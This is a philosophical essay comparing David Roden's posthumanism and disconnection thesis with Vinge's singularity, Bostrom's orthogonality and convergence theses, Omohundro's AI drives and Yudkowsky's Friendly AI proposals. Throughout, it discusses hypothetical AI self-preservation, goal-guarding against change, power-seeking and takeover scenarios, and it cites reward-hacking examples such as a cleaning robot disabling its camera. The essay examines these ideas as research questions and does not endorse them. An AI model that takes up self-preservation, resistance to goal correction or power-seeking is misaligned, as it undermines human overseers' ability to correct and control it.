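# David Roden's speculative posthumanism compared with the singularity, orthogonality and Friendly AI arguments

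## What Roden means by "posthuman" and what he takes from Vinge

David Roden is a British philosopher who writes mainly on the mind, metaphysics and posthumanism. He taught at the Open University from 2002 to 2022, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He argues that human technology could produce successors who are no longer human, and that we cannot know beforehand what they would be like or what they would value.

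Roden starts from Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that intelligence greater than ours would soon end human dominance of the planet. Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky consider the same prospect but focus mainly on machines. Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal. Yudkowsky set out to learn how to build what he calls Friendly AI, a machine that has and keeps goals that benefit humanity.

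### Vinge's singularity

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, and its steady progress led Vinge to expect superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

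Making better minds is intellectual work, so minds better than ours would do it better and faster than we do, and the minds they made would do it faster still. The statistician I. J. Good had described this process in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge compared it with the earlier speedup from natural selection to human thought. Natural selection tests designs through the survival or death of animals, whereas humans can simulate the test in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Entities that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. Vinge called this point the Singularity because there "our models must be discarded".

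Vinge thought a human-like mind running very fast would be only "weakly" superhuman, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Strongly superhuman minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, grow or shrink to fit a problem, and communicate far faster than speech allows. Vinge therefore thought the new era "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", a frame that in his view presupposes separate, unchanging minds with thin channels between them. He added that some notions of ethics would still apply. Roden later borrowed the phrase and applied it to posthumans themselves, but left out that qualification.

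### The weaker claim underneath

Vinge's argument can fail at several points. He conceded one himself: if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and the runaway might never start. Roden stresses another in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), a paper for a collection on the singularity. The technology has to be what the philosopher David Chalmers calls "extendible", meaning that improving it yields a corresponding improvement in the intelligence it makes. Sexual reproduction makes human-level minds but is not extendible, because improving it does not produce more intelligent children. Roden does not claim to know whether an extendible method exists, or whether greater-than-human intelligence is possible at all.

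Roden instead examines what Vinge's prediction presupposes, which is that our technical activity might generate forms of life significantly alien to ours. This can be true even if the prediction is false. Roden calls the presupposition speculative posthumanism and states it only as a possibility, that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. Superintelligence could bring this about, but the claim does not require it. The change could be slow, and it could come from biology or from machines that never redesign themselves. Roden gives no date for it.

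Roden's claim is easier to defend because it is modest. His evidence is that natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and that there is no particular reason to think new forms will stop appearing now. This is a good reason not to rule posthumans out, but it supports little more than that. Natural selection had an immense amount of time, and its record does not show that any technology we are likely to have could do something comparable.

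Roden also insists that the claim is about what could exist, not what would be good. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) calls it an "egregious mistake" to confuse speculative posthumanism with transhumanism, the ethical view that we should use technology to enhance capacities such as intelligence or empathy. He turns to ethics later, with a dilemma he calls the posthuman impasse, in which we ought to evaluate the successors we may create but may be unable to.

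An objection from the humanities strongly influenced the rest of the theory. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles and the philosopher Andy Clark hold that tools have always helped to make people what they are. Someone who does a long sum on paper, for example, is thinking partly with the paper. If humans have always been cyborgs, then brain implants and clever gadgets continue a long-standing practice, and Clark concludes that we should stop believing in a posthuman future. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, accepts the premise but resists the conclusion, because parts of a system made of people and tools can split off from it.

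### Building the disconnection thesis

Roden distinguishes two senses of "human". Narrow humans are members of the biological species *Homo sapiens*. The Wide Human is the network of people, technologies, languages and institutions that depend on one another to function. A city or a financial market depends on people much as an animal depends on its vital organs. People, in turn, can calculate with arbitrarily large numbers only because they have learned routines such as long division and inherited a system of numerals. Culture has also changed human biology. Dairy farming, which Roden dates to around 10,000 BC, favored genes that let adults digest milk.

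An entity counts as a wide human so long as it depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes something to its operation. Next Roden needs a notion of descent that covers uploaded minds and artificial intelligences as well as children. He defines it recursively, in the way a mathematician defines a sequence by a first term and a rule for getting the next. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process, and the cause of that process is either

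- a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or a mixture (the basis clause), or
- a wide human descendant (the recursive clause).

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI, that AI designs a second, and the second designs a third. The first qualifies under the basis clause and the other two under the recursive clause, even if no person was involved in making the third. Descent of this kind concerns only a thing's origin and does not make it human.

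A wide human descendant is then posthuman if and only if

- it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- it is a wide descendant of such a being.

This is the disconnection thesis. A disconnection occurs when some part of the Wide Human changes so much that it can function and replicate outside the network. The second condition covers later generations. A being born outside the Wide Human never belonged to it and so cannot have ceased to belong, but it would be odd to call the parent posthuman and not the child.

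Roden's earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, used the name "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that posthuman lives are closed to human understanding or beyond human values. The finished paper uses it for the break itself and treats whether humans could understand posthumans as a separate question.

On this account, being human is more like being part of a team than having a certain property. Roden considers this an advantage because the more familiar approach requires a human essence, a set of features that every human must have. He doubts that essences play any role in scientific explanation, and many biologists and philosophers already treat a species as a scattered individual with a history. His definition can be accepted even by someone who believes in a human essence, because it doesn't refer to one.

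### Three cases

A pet pig and a mobile phone are both wide humans in Roden's sense, since they depend on the network and contribute to it. Roden describes posthumans as wide human descendants gone "feral", but the metaphor is loose. A pig that escaped and bred in the woods would seem to fail the first condition, because it left without any technical alteration. A discarded phone is a harder case, since it no longer does anything for anyone, and on the 2013 wording one might argue that it has left the Wide Human. In the 2018 paper, Roden stipulates that only agents can disconnect, which excludes wrecks, ruins and dead phones.

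An AI that sustained itself would pass Roden's test for being posthuman, however intelligent it was. Roden said that the AI of his day had not disconnected because people had to build and maintain it, and other human artifacts had to power it. Most of this still holds. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed a milestone very close to Roden's, a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. With hardware like today's, such a population would have to run robots that repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and construct buildings to house the chips. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the necessary capabilities in January 2026, but she also noted that AI companies were automating as much of their own research as they could. This has begun to reduce AI's dependence on people to build it, but not its dependence on people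 for maintenance or on human artifacts for power.

People disagree about how long the others will last. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. She thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years, because robots have to become cheap, durable and easy to repair before they can replace people in jobs like climbing telephone poles. These are guesses, and Cotra says she would like someone to map the whole production chain and count the people in it.

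Cotra's milestone and Roden's test differ in some cases. The Wide Human contains machines as well as people, so an AI population that ran inherited power stations would have taken part of the network with it. Roden can allow for this, since any part of the Wide Human may become independent, presumably including a whole industry. The harder case, which Cotra considers plausible, is that AI systems take over the world while people still do key physical jobs for them. Under the 2013 test, those systems would still be wide humans even though they ruled us. The 2018 paper makes this less clear, because there Roden also describes disconnection as acquiring purposes that humans did not set.

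The last case involves people, or their descendants, who no longer think in anything like language. Roden imagines groups who share "non-symbolic workspaces", a rich common medium of thought without sentences. Over time they might stop having beliefs and desires that a sentence can state, such as the belief that snow is white. They and our unmodified descendants could then no longer take part in each other's societies, and the two groups would separate as a new species splits from an old one. The separation could be gradual, and it could be partial if some of them kept a little capacity for conversation.

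This case stretches the definition. A group that cannot talk to us may still depend on our farms for food, and under a strict reading it would not have disconnected until it could feed itself. Roden includes it by using a looser formula, under which a disconnection could follow wherever the two groups' feasible forms of association no longer overlap. The paper thus shifts between a material and a social sense of independence.

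### Why independence and not greater capacity

Most discussions of the posthuman assume that posthumans would be better than us at something. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. The central capacities he lists are healthspan, cognition and emotion. He pictures someone celebrating a 170th birthday in perfect health, who has invented new art forms and listens to music that is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. Bostrom counts this person as posthuman, but Roden would count him or her as a wide human, at least until he or she can live outside the human network.

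Roden objects that a scale of more and less cannot capture every way of ceasing to be human. The thinkers without language have lost one central capacity and gained another for which we have no concept, and nobody could say whether that puts them above or below us. He also cites the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective with great technical power whose individual members have lost their capacity for reflection. This example is weaker than he suggests, because the collective as a whole has formidable cognition and Bostrom requires only one posthuman capacity.

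The two definitions also have different purposes. Bostrom wants to show that some posthuman lives would be very good and that it could be good for us to have them, so he needs a definition that picks out candidates for a good life. He grants that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and even suspects that the word "posthuman" causes more confusion than clarity. Roden wants to leave open whether there is any common standard for judging such lives, so his definition might also include beings altered for the worse. He replies that beings with less than human capacities are unlikely to manage on their own, though he cannot rule it out.

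Nicholas Agar is closer to Roden, since he also rejects the idea of a human essence. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, reports that Agar defines a species as a set of beings normally able and willing to reproduce with one another. Agar therefore thinks that radical enhancement could create a new, posthuman species by creating a reproductive barrier. Roden objects that this criterion fits the evolutionary past better than a technological future. Genetic engineers can already move genes across species boundaries, which makes reproductive barriers matter less, and the criterion doesn't apply to beings that do not reproduce sexually, including every AI and uploaded mind. Bronstein has a similar worry about a future in which reproduction happens in a petri dish, and suggests that Agar could define a species by a shared act of *social* reproduction, which would bring his view much closer to Roden's.

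### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

The definition covers where posthumans would come from and how they would be related to us, but not what their minds would be like. Roden argues separately for *unbounded* posthumanism, the view that human experience and social practice set no known limits on what posthuman minds or agents could be like. A *bounded* posthumanist holds that any mind or agent must share some basic structure with ours. Roden's example is Daryl Wennemann, who follows Kant in thinking that a true agent is a person, someone who can answer to reasons as a member of a moral community. On Wennemann's view, posthumans might have metal bodies and peculiar habits, but they would be social beings and arguably users of language.

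Roden attacks the two usual sources of such limits. One is the study of experience from within. Some philosophers hold that any mind would need the felt flow of time, because without it there could be no experience of a world at all. Roden answers that parts of our experience are "dark", meaning that having them tells us little about them. Time seems to flow continuously, but to know that it does, we would have to inspect it in ever finer detail, which our attention and memory can't do. If we can't discern the structure of our own experience by having it, we are poorly placed to say how every other mind's experience must be structured.

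The other source is social practice, on the theory that being an agent means taking part in practices with norms. Someone has to be able to recognize behavior as following a norm, and Roden thinks the theory can explain that ability only by appealing to a competent interpreter. But an interpreter is already an agent, and the theory has not explained the interpreter's competence.

Roden replaces these standards with a thin notion of "functional autonomy", the capacity of a system to maintain itself and make use of the world around it. The review of *Posthuman Life* (2014) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that he doesn't adequately distinguish agents from moral agents, and that he reduces morality to reflection and deliberation at the expense of emotion and motivation. This criticism affects how much we could infer about nonhuman agents' conduct from the fact that they are agents,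 but not the claim that such agents are possible.

The claim that we know of no limits does not imply that posthumans would be incomprehensible. In 2010 Roden compared the singularity to Kant's thing-in-itself, which humans cannot know. He is more careful in the 2013 paper, where he argues that if humans have no fixed essence, there is no fixed list of things they can never understand, and that the technology that made posthumans might also provide interfaces to them.

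By 2018 this openness had begun to cause problems for Roden's definition. That year he considered a "hyperplastic" agent, which can alter any part of itself and has no stable form to maintain, and conceded that we might be unable to recognize it as an agent. Since only agents can disconnect, Roden accepts that his thesis gives no criterion for telling when a disconnection has happened.

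## Can the goals of a self-modifying AI be predicted?

Roden's definition of a posthuman doesn't specify what a posthuman would want. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro think we could predict some of an advanced AI's aims without knowing its ultimate purpose, because almost any goal would give it reasons, for example, to stay in existence and to keep that goal. Roden borrowed the idea of a self-rewriting machine from Omohundro but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if an agent could alter itself freely enough, nobody, including the agent itself, could predict its behavior by asking what it believes or wants.

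### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine might use this skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and becoming a better planner would not by itself make the sand-counting machine switch to curing diseases.

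The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a self-modifying mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a goal of our choosing might still be hard in practice.

The orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought him irrational, but Bostrom replies that he could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, Bostrom argues, a superintelligence might be unable to appreciate moral truths and still be very good at achieving its goals.

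Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting what such a machine would do:

- *Design.* If programmers succeed in building a system that stably pursues a certain goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal.
- *Inheritance.* An AI copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
- *Convergent reasons.* Some subgoals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

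The last of these is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's subgoals are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. He doesn't claim that this makes a superintelligence easy to predict, since it might get its resources by a method no human would think of, perhaps using physics we haven't discovered.

We can use a machine's design and inheritance to predict its later behavior only if it keeps the goals it started with. If the machine can rewrite itself, prediction therefore depends largely on whether it would want to keep those goals.

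### Why an agent might keep its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that goal-seeking AI systems would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He expects such systems to study and improve themselves, and self-improving systems to clarify their goals by writing them as a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In a transcribed talk, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing machine that we also want to play checkers. It has to decide which game to play, and a utility function sets how much weight each game gets.

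An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it would make fewer if that goal changed. This would be a bad result by its current goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal. Bostrom considers this reason more fundamental than the reason to survive. Software can copy itself and move between computers, so it doesn't need to preserve any particular body, but something must keep pursuing the goal. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people have good reason to file a tax return without feeling an urge to do it.

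In exceptional cases, an agent has reason to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or drop part of its utility function because storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent whose only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the right button would give it that same goal, but pushing the left button would make it want to push only the right one. If it pushes left now, it will want to push right next time, which will make it want to push left again, and so on. The agent best achieves its original goal by letting it change. In all these cases, someone who knew the old goal and the situation could still work out why the agent's goals changed.

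Gallow also tested the convergence thesis with decision theory. Gallow represented an agent's desires by assigning a random number to each possible world, then worked out what a perfectly rational agent with those desires would do. An act counts as convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than chance would suggest, which with three options means more than one time in three. Gallow found biases toward keeping one's desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Goal preservation is thus one of the better-supported items on Bostrom's list, but a bias is much weaker than a guarantee, and Gallow assumes that the agent has desires.

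An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the orthogonality thesis assumes a narrow, instrumental intelligence that works toward whatever goal it is given. A machine with general intelligence like ours, only greater, could ask whether a goal such as counting sand was worth pursuing. People revise their goals this way, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence would be unable or unwilling to do the same.

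This is a fair warning against treating goals as fixed, but the human evidence may not apply to machines. People have many conflicting aims and can judge one by another. A machine with a single final goal would have nothing else to judge it by unless reason alone supplied a standard, and whether reason can do so is the point in dispute.

### Roden's hyperplastic agent

In his short 2015 paper *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden considers a more extreme possibility, a "hyperplastic" agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure and still be an agent capable of making such changes. He credits Omohundro's essay with the original inspiration, and his CV also lists a 2013 magazine essay on Omohundro's drives.

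The argument relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of the mind, *anomalous monism*. Davidson held that mental events cause physical events and are caused by them, that strict laws cover all causes and effects, and that no strict laws allow us to predict mental events. He reconciled these claims, which seem to conflict, by saying that a law covers two events only under some description. Suppose Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin. Her belief is also an event in her brain, and a law of physics might connect that event with the light that reached her eyes, but no law connects blood in kitchens with beliefs about murder.

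Davidson thought there could be no such law because we attribute beliefs by trying to make sense of the whole person. Learning more about what Helen wants or says may therefore lead us to revise what we think she believes. When we apply a physical theory, we don't try to interpret its objects as reasonable.

From this Roden argues roughly as follows:

1. Every mental event is a physical event, but no strict laws connect physical descriptions with mental ones.
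2. A hyperplastic agent can alter any of its physical states. For any belief or desire it has, there is some alteration after which it would no longer have it.
3. Without laws connecting the two, the agent cannot deduce from a physical alteration what it will believe or want afterward.
4. Past experience won't help much either. Rough rules about which physical changes have which mental effects hold for creatures whose basic design stays fairly constant, and this agent's need not.
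5. The agent therefore cannot use intentional psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behavior by beliefs, desires and intentions, to plan its alterations or predict its own behavior. Other hyperplastic agents can't use it to predict this one, and neither can we.

Roden's example is an agent with unpleasant memories linked to the taste of milk. A human might need hours of therapy to get rid of them. The hyperplastic agent finds the groups of neurons involved (or the equivalent parts of any kind of machine) and changes their connections so that remembering milk no longer sets off the bad memories. It can work out which groups will now activate which others, but according to the argument it cannot deduce that it will be indifferent to milk, or that it will still believe that sour milk makes it ill. Nor can it assume that it will keep a belief until it finds evidence against it, because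 its next change to itself might remove the belief regardless of the evidence.

The example fits the argument awkwardly, because to find the right neurons the agent must already know which ones go with the bad memories. According to Roden's argument, the agent can't rely on this kind of connection between the physical and the mental. Roden could answer that it learned the connection while its design was stable and can't count on it afterward. But then the agent could largely predict the effect of a single small edit, and the problem would arise only after many edits had changed its basic design.

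### Would it still have a goal?

Roden's paper does not discuss the orthogonality thesis, so any comparison with Bostrom is an inference. Both philosophers deny that greater intelligence must bring humanlike goals. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could have a goal that is very strange but that we could still state, such as counting sand. If Roden is right, we might learn nothing useful about a hyperplastic agent from describing its goals in this way.

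The conflict is smaller than it looks because Roden doesn't think a hyperplastic agent would alter itself at random. He supposes that it has an "Agenda", which rules out changes that would kill it or end its hyperplasticity and may list other outcomes for it to bring about. The Agenda must be stated in terms the agent can check against its physical makeup. A utility function could meet this condition if it ranked physical states of the world, so a hyperplastic agent might maximize something without having any desires in Davidson's sense. Bostrom similarly allows that a highly intelligent system might contain nothing that clearly corresponds to our "beliefs" and "desires" and still be motivated to pursue a final goal.

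Some goals would translate better than others. "Maximize the amount of iron in this region" is already close to a physical description. A paperclip is defined by its use in holding papers together, so a goal about paperclips involves people and their purposes, and "promote human welfare" depends on psychological terms throughout. Roden's argument therefore applies more strongly to the goals we would most want a machine to have than to the simple, alien ones that Bostrom uses as warnings.

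Of the first two items on the Agenda, staying alive is also on Bostrom's list, and keeping the power to alter oneself resembles Gallow's bias toward having more choices later. Roden stipulates these aims rather than deriving them from other aims. Even so, if a hyperplastic agent had them, we could predict, for example, that it would avoid destroying itself.

Roden's argument also depends on Davidson being right, which Roden says he is assuming. He mentions the reply that psychology is not special, because perhaps no science has strict laws of the kind Davidson demands. Engineers predict the behavior of bridges without strict laws about bridges, and an agent might predict its own moods in the same way. It could also copy itself, try an edit on the copy and see what happened. This would work less well the further the copy departed from anything the agent had known before, so the argument depends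 more on premise 4, about rough rules, than on Davidson's denial of strict laws.

An agent might also choose not to edit itself much. The ability to delete a belief tomorrow doesn't make an agent's beliefs unpredictable, just as the ability to emigrate tomorrow doesn't make a person's address unpredictable. If Omohundro is right, an agent with a goal has a reason to leave that goal alone, and its Agenda could forbid changes to the relevant circuits. Roden could object that the agent still has to know which circuits those are and that they will keep doing the same job when everything around them changes. This is a serious problem for an agent that constantly rebuilds itself, but much less serious for one that makes occasional improvements and tests them.

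Roden later called hyperplasticity an "ideal limit" and conceded that it may not be possible to any significant degree in worlds like ours. He said he meant the idea to be "salutary not demonstrative", a warning that our notion of an agent may be parochial. The argument is more convincing as a warning. It gives a reason to expect intentional psychology to become less reliable as an agent changes its own design more deeply, but not to expect it to fail for every AI that can modify itself.

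### Recent doubts about AI goals

Philosophers have also questioned whether Bostrom's conclusions about behavior follow even for an agent with ordinary, stable goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that intelligent agents will probably seek it, and the much stronger claim that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

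Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the leading mathematical ones establish the strongest claim. Many of the best-known examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal involve simple systems, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but instead collected keys and ignored the chests. But language models understand a good deal about what people want. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

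That exchange is weak evidence because it shows only that the model could state the moral reasons, whereas Bostrom worries about a machine that knows what we value and isn't moved by it. The distinction between wanting power and wanting it regardless of the consequences is more important. How an agent weighs those consequences depends on its other goals, so we can't predict from the usefulness of power alone how far the agent would go to get it.

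Thorstad notes in passing that many arguments for convergence assume that AI systems are well described as having goals and optimizing for them. Kiefer (2025) challenges this assumption in *On the possibility of deep alignment*. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by attributing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Kiefer thinks we can't take the success of this strategy for granted with AI systems that merely behave as if they shared our values. On Kiefer's account, desire in living things arises from physical processes that are inseparable from thinking. A digital computer is built to protect its program from random fluctuations in its parts, so Kiefer concludes that a digital "agent" has no desires.

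This is almost the reverse of Roden's reason. His agent is hard to interpret because it can change its own physical workings, whereas Kiefer's digital agent lacks desires because its program is isolated from its physical workings. Kiefer's conclusion also has less bearing on prediction than it might seem to. One of the examples is a cleaning robot that gets a reward whenever its sensors register no mess, and that might therefore switch off its camera. We can foresee this behavior from what earns the reward, whether or not the robot wants anything.

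### Roden's changing views on intelligibility

Roden's answer to whether humans could understand posthumans has changed. In a 2010 paper, Roden compared the singularity to Kant's thing-in-itself but replaced the comparison by the end. The comparison assumes that human thought has a fixed form with fixed limits, and we have no such form if tools and culture have always shaped how we think. Roden suggests instead that we could not know in advance how posthumans would differ from us, but might come to understand them by taking part in the changes that produced them.

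In 2013 Roden went further. Because he rejected the idea of a human essence, he saw no grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle. His possible interfaces between humans and posthumans included thinkers who could use both our format of thought and a posthuman one.

In 2015, Roden called hyperplastic agents "radically uninterpretable", concluding that we could not understand them without abandoning the concepts we now use to understand ourselves. *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017) states more explicitly that they would not be interpretable for creatures who think in language and exchange reasons, "which is not to say that they would be uninterpretable *tout court*". We, or something descended from us, might find another way to interpret them. Roden has never described what that way would be, so the difference from his 2013 position is mostly one of optimism.

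The change in 2018 is deeper, because hyperplastic agents don't fit even Roden's thin notion of an agent as a self-maintaining system. Roden asks whether we can even conceive of an agent that we could not recognize as one. He presents the problem as an argument between two sea monsters, Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla holds that some agents lie beyond our ability to recognize them. Charybdis finds this absurd, because a concept can't cover things to which nobody could apply it. Roden thinks that siding with Charybdis leaves us with little more than "agents are the things we call agents", which doesn't help us work out what might exist after us. Unbounded posthumanism therefore casts doubt on the idea of an agent that it depended on.

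### Must an agent be interpretable?

Some philosophers, including Davidson, have argued that a creature needs language to have beliefs. Davidson argued that to believe something is to hold it true, which requires some grasp of the possibility of being wrong. This requires the concept of a belief, which he thought one can have only by attributing true and false beliefs to others in a shared language. A dog may seem to know that its master is home. But if its master is the president of the bank, Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle whether the dog also knows that the president of the bank is home, because the dog doesn't speak.

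Robert Brandom reaches a similar position by starting from social practice. We can describe a frog as wanting a fly, but he thinks the frog has this desire only because we describe it that way. In his view, only creatures who hold one another to commitments, by giving and asking for reasons, have beliefs and intentions in their own right. On either view, a hyperplastic thing that nobody could interpret would have no goals at all, rather than mysterious ones.

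This reply is especially awkward for Roden because his own argument depends on Davidson, who held that no strict laws govern beliefs because we attribute them by making sense of a whole person. Someone who accepts that can hardly say that something no one could make sense of has hidden beliefs. Roden's best course is to say that the hyperplastic agent has no beliefs and is an agent anyway. But he introduces the Agenda by saying that the agent would "wish" to alter itself in certain ways, so he needs to explain what a wish is without intentional psychology.

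Roden answers Brandom by asking how creatures without norms could have acquired them. Brandom imagines a simple community in which a doorkeeper lets in whoever hands over a ticket, and in doing so treats ticket holders as entitled to enter. But the doorkeeper's behavior fits other rules equally well. Perhaps only ticket holders born within five miles may enter, or perhaps nobody may and the doorkeeper is making a mistake. A competent interpreter might pick out the right rule, but the theory doesn't explain the interpreter. Roden makes the same objection in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* to Ray Brassier, who also explains agency as rule-following. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), by a defender of Brandom, takes the problem seriously and suggests that Brandom's later work on Hegel can be read as an attempt to solve it.

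Roden's objection doesn't establish that uninterpretable agents are possible. He calls the appeal to interpreters unilluminating, not false. If we don't know what makes something an interpreter, we can't use interpretability to prove that every agent must resemble us, but we still have no positive reason to believe in agents that nobody could interpret.

Whether a powerful machine counts as an agent may matter less for predicting its behavior than either side supposes. Bostrom warns that asking whether a system meets our standards of rationality should not make us overlook systems that fail them and are "nevertheless very powerful". A machine without goals in Davidson's or Brandom's sense could still take over a power station. We would then have to predict what it would do from how it was built and how it had behaved, and both would be poor guides if it kept rebuilding itself.

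## Can the values of our successors be settled in advance?

If a machine's design is one of our better guides to its behavior, its designers might try to give it good values from the start. Yudkowsky has spent most of his career working on how to do this. Roden doubts that we can evaluate posthuman lives before any exist, and concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman.

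### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that can make real-world plans. He wanted a solution that would still work if the system became far more intelligent than its makers. This ruled out keeping it ignorant or giving it false beliefs, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could control it by force either, so its good behavior would have to come from its own goals.

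Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, even if its programmers belonged to the wrong party. Likewise, he wanted a "truly perfect" Friendly AI to act morally even if all its programmers were mistaken about what morality required. He was describing an ideal and set aside the compromises a real design might need.

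Yudkowsky also warned against imagining AIs as people. He thought that stories about AIs rebelling against us or befriending us come from social instincts that evolved in humans, and that selfishness evolved too. A machine without our evolutionary history would not necessarily resent its makers or care about them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a Friendly AI should act on humanity's *volition*, meaning what people would choose if they knew better. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him, since his volition is to have box B. The AI would estimate what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would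 then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

This differs from a majority vote because 10% of people with a strong, clear preference could outweigh 60% with a weak, confused one. The AI would also need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, especially when the wish is far from anything we now understand. If it calculated that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, Yudkowsky would have it stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not fill our lives with cheesecake.

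He meant this as a starting point. The AI would use the procedure to work out what we want a superintelligence to do, and the answer might be to replace the procedure or shut the AI down. So he hoped to settle a method for finding values in advance and leave most of the values open. He rejected lists of moral principles because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that followed ten rules perfectly could still violate every value the rules left out. He also admitted that the problems he was still working on might be "impossible or ill-defined".

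Even a method for settling values has to be chosen. When Yudkowsky restated his views in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson replied that even a procedure that considers everyone's wishes reflects what its designers love, and that many people would regard imposing it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who volunteers to divide a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie. This is a good defense against the charge of tyranny, but the procedure still isn't neutral, because it starts from people now alive and would count posthumans only if our extrapolated selves wanted it to.

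Yudkowsky later became more cautious about using coherent extrapolated volition at all. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only for a second AI, built after a first one with a simpler task. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of combining people's wishes, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be a hundred times as bad as heaven would be good. The 1% chance that one of them becomes dictator then cancels the value of heaven, so this group could demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out the plan.

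### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky thought a rough copy of human values would not be enough. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future without detailed inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". In one of his examples, a mind with nearly all our values except our dislike of repetition might replay a single, highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having helped a friend but not care whether the friend existed. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, although he wasn't sure this was possible. He claimed that there was more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, though not that this was true of every value.

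Yudkowsky's concern for preserving human values is less parochial than it may sound. He says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, and he expects one if things go right. Someone who prefers such a galaxy to one full of paperclips is applying human values, and most possible goal-maximizing machines would not share that preference. They would explore for a while, find the best option available and repeat it.

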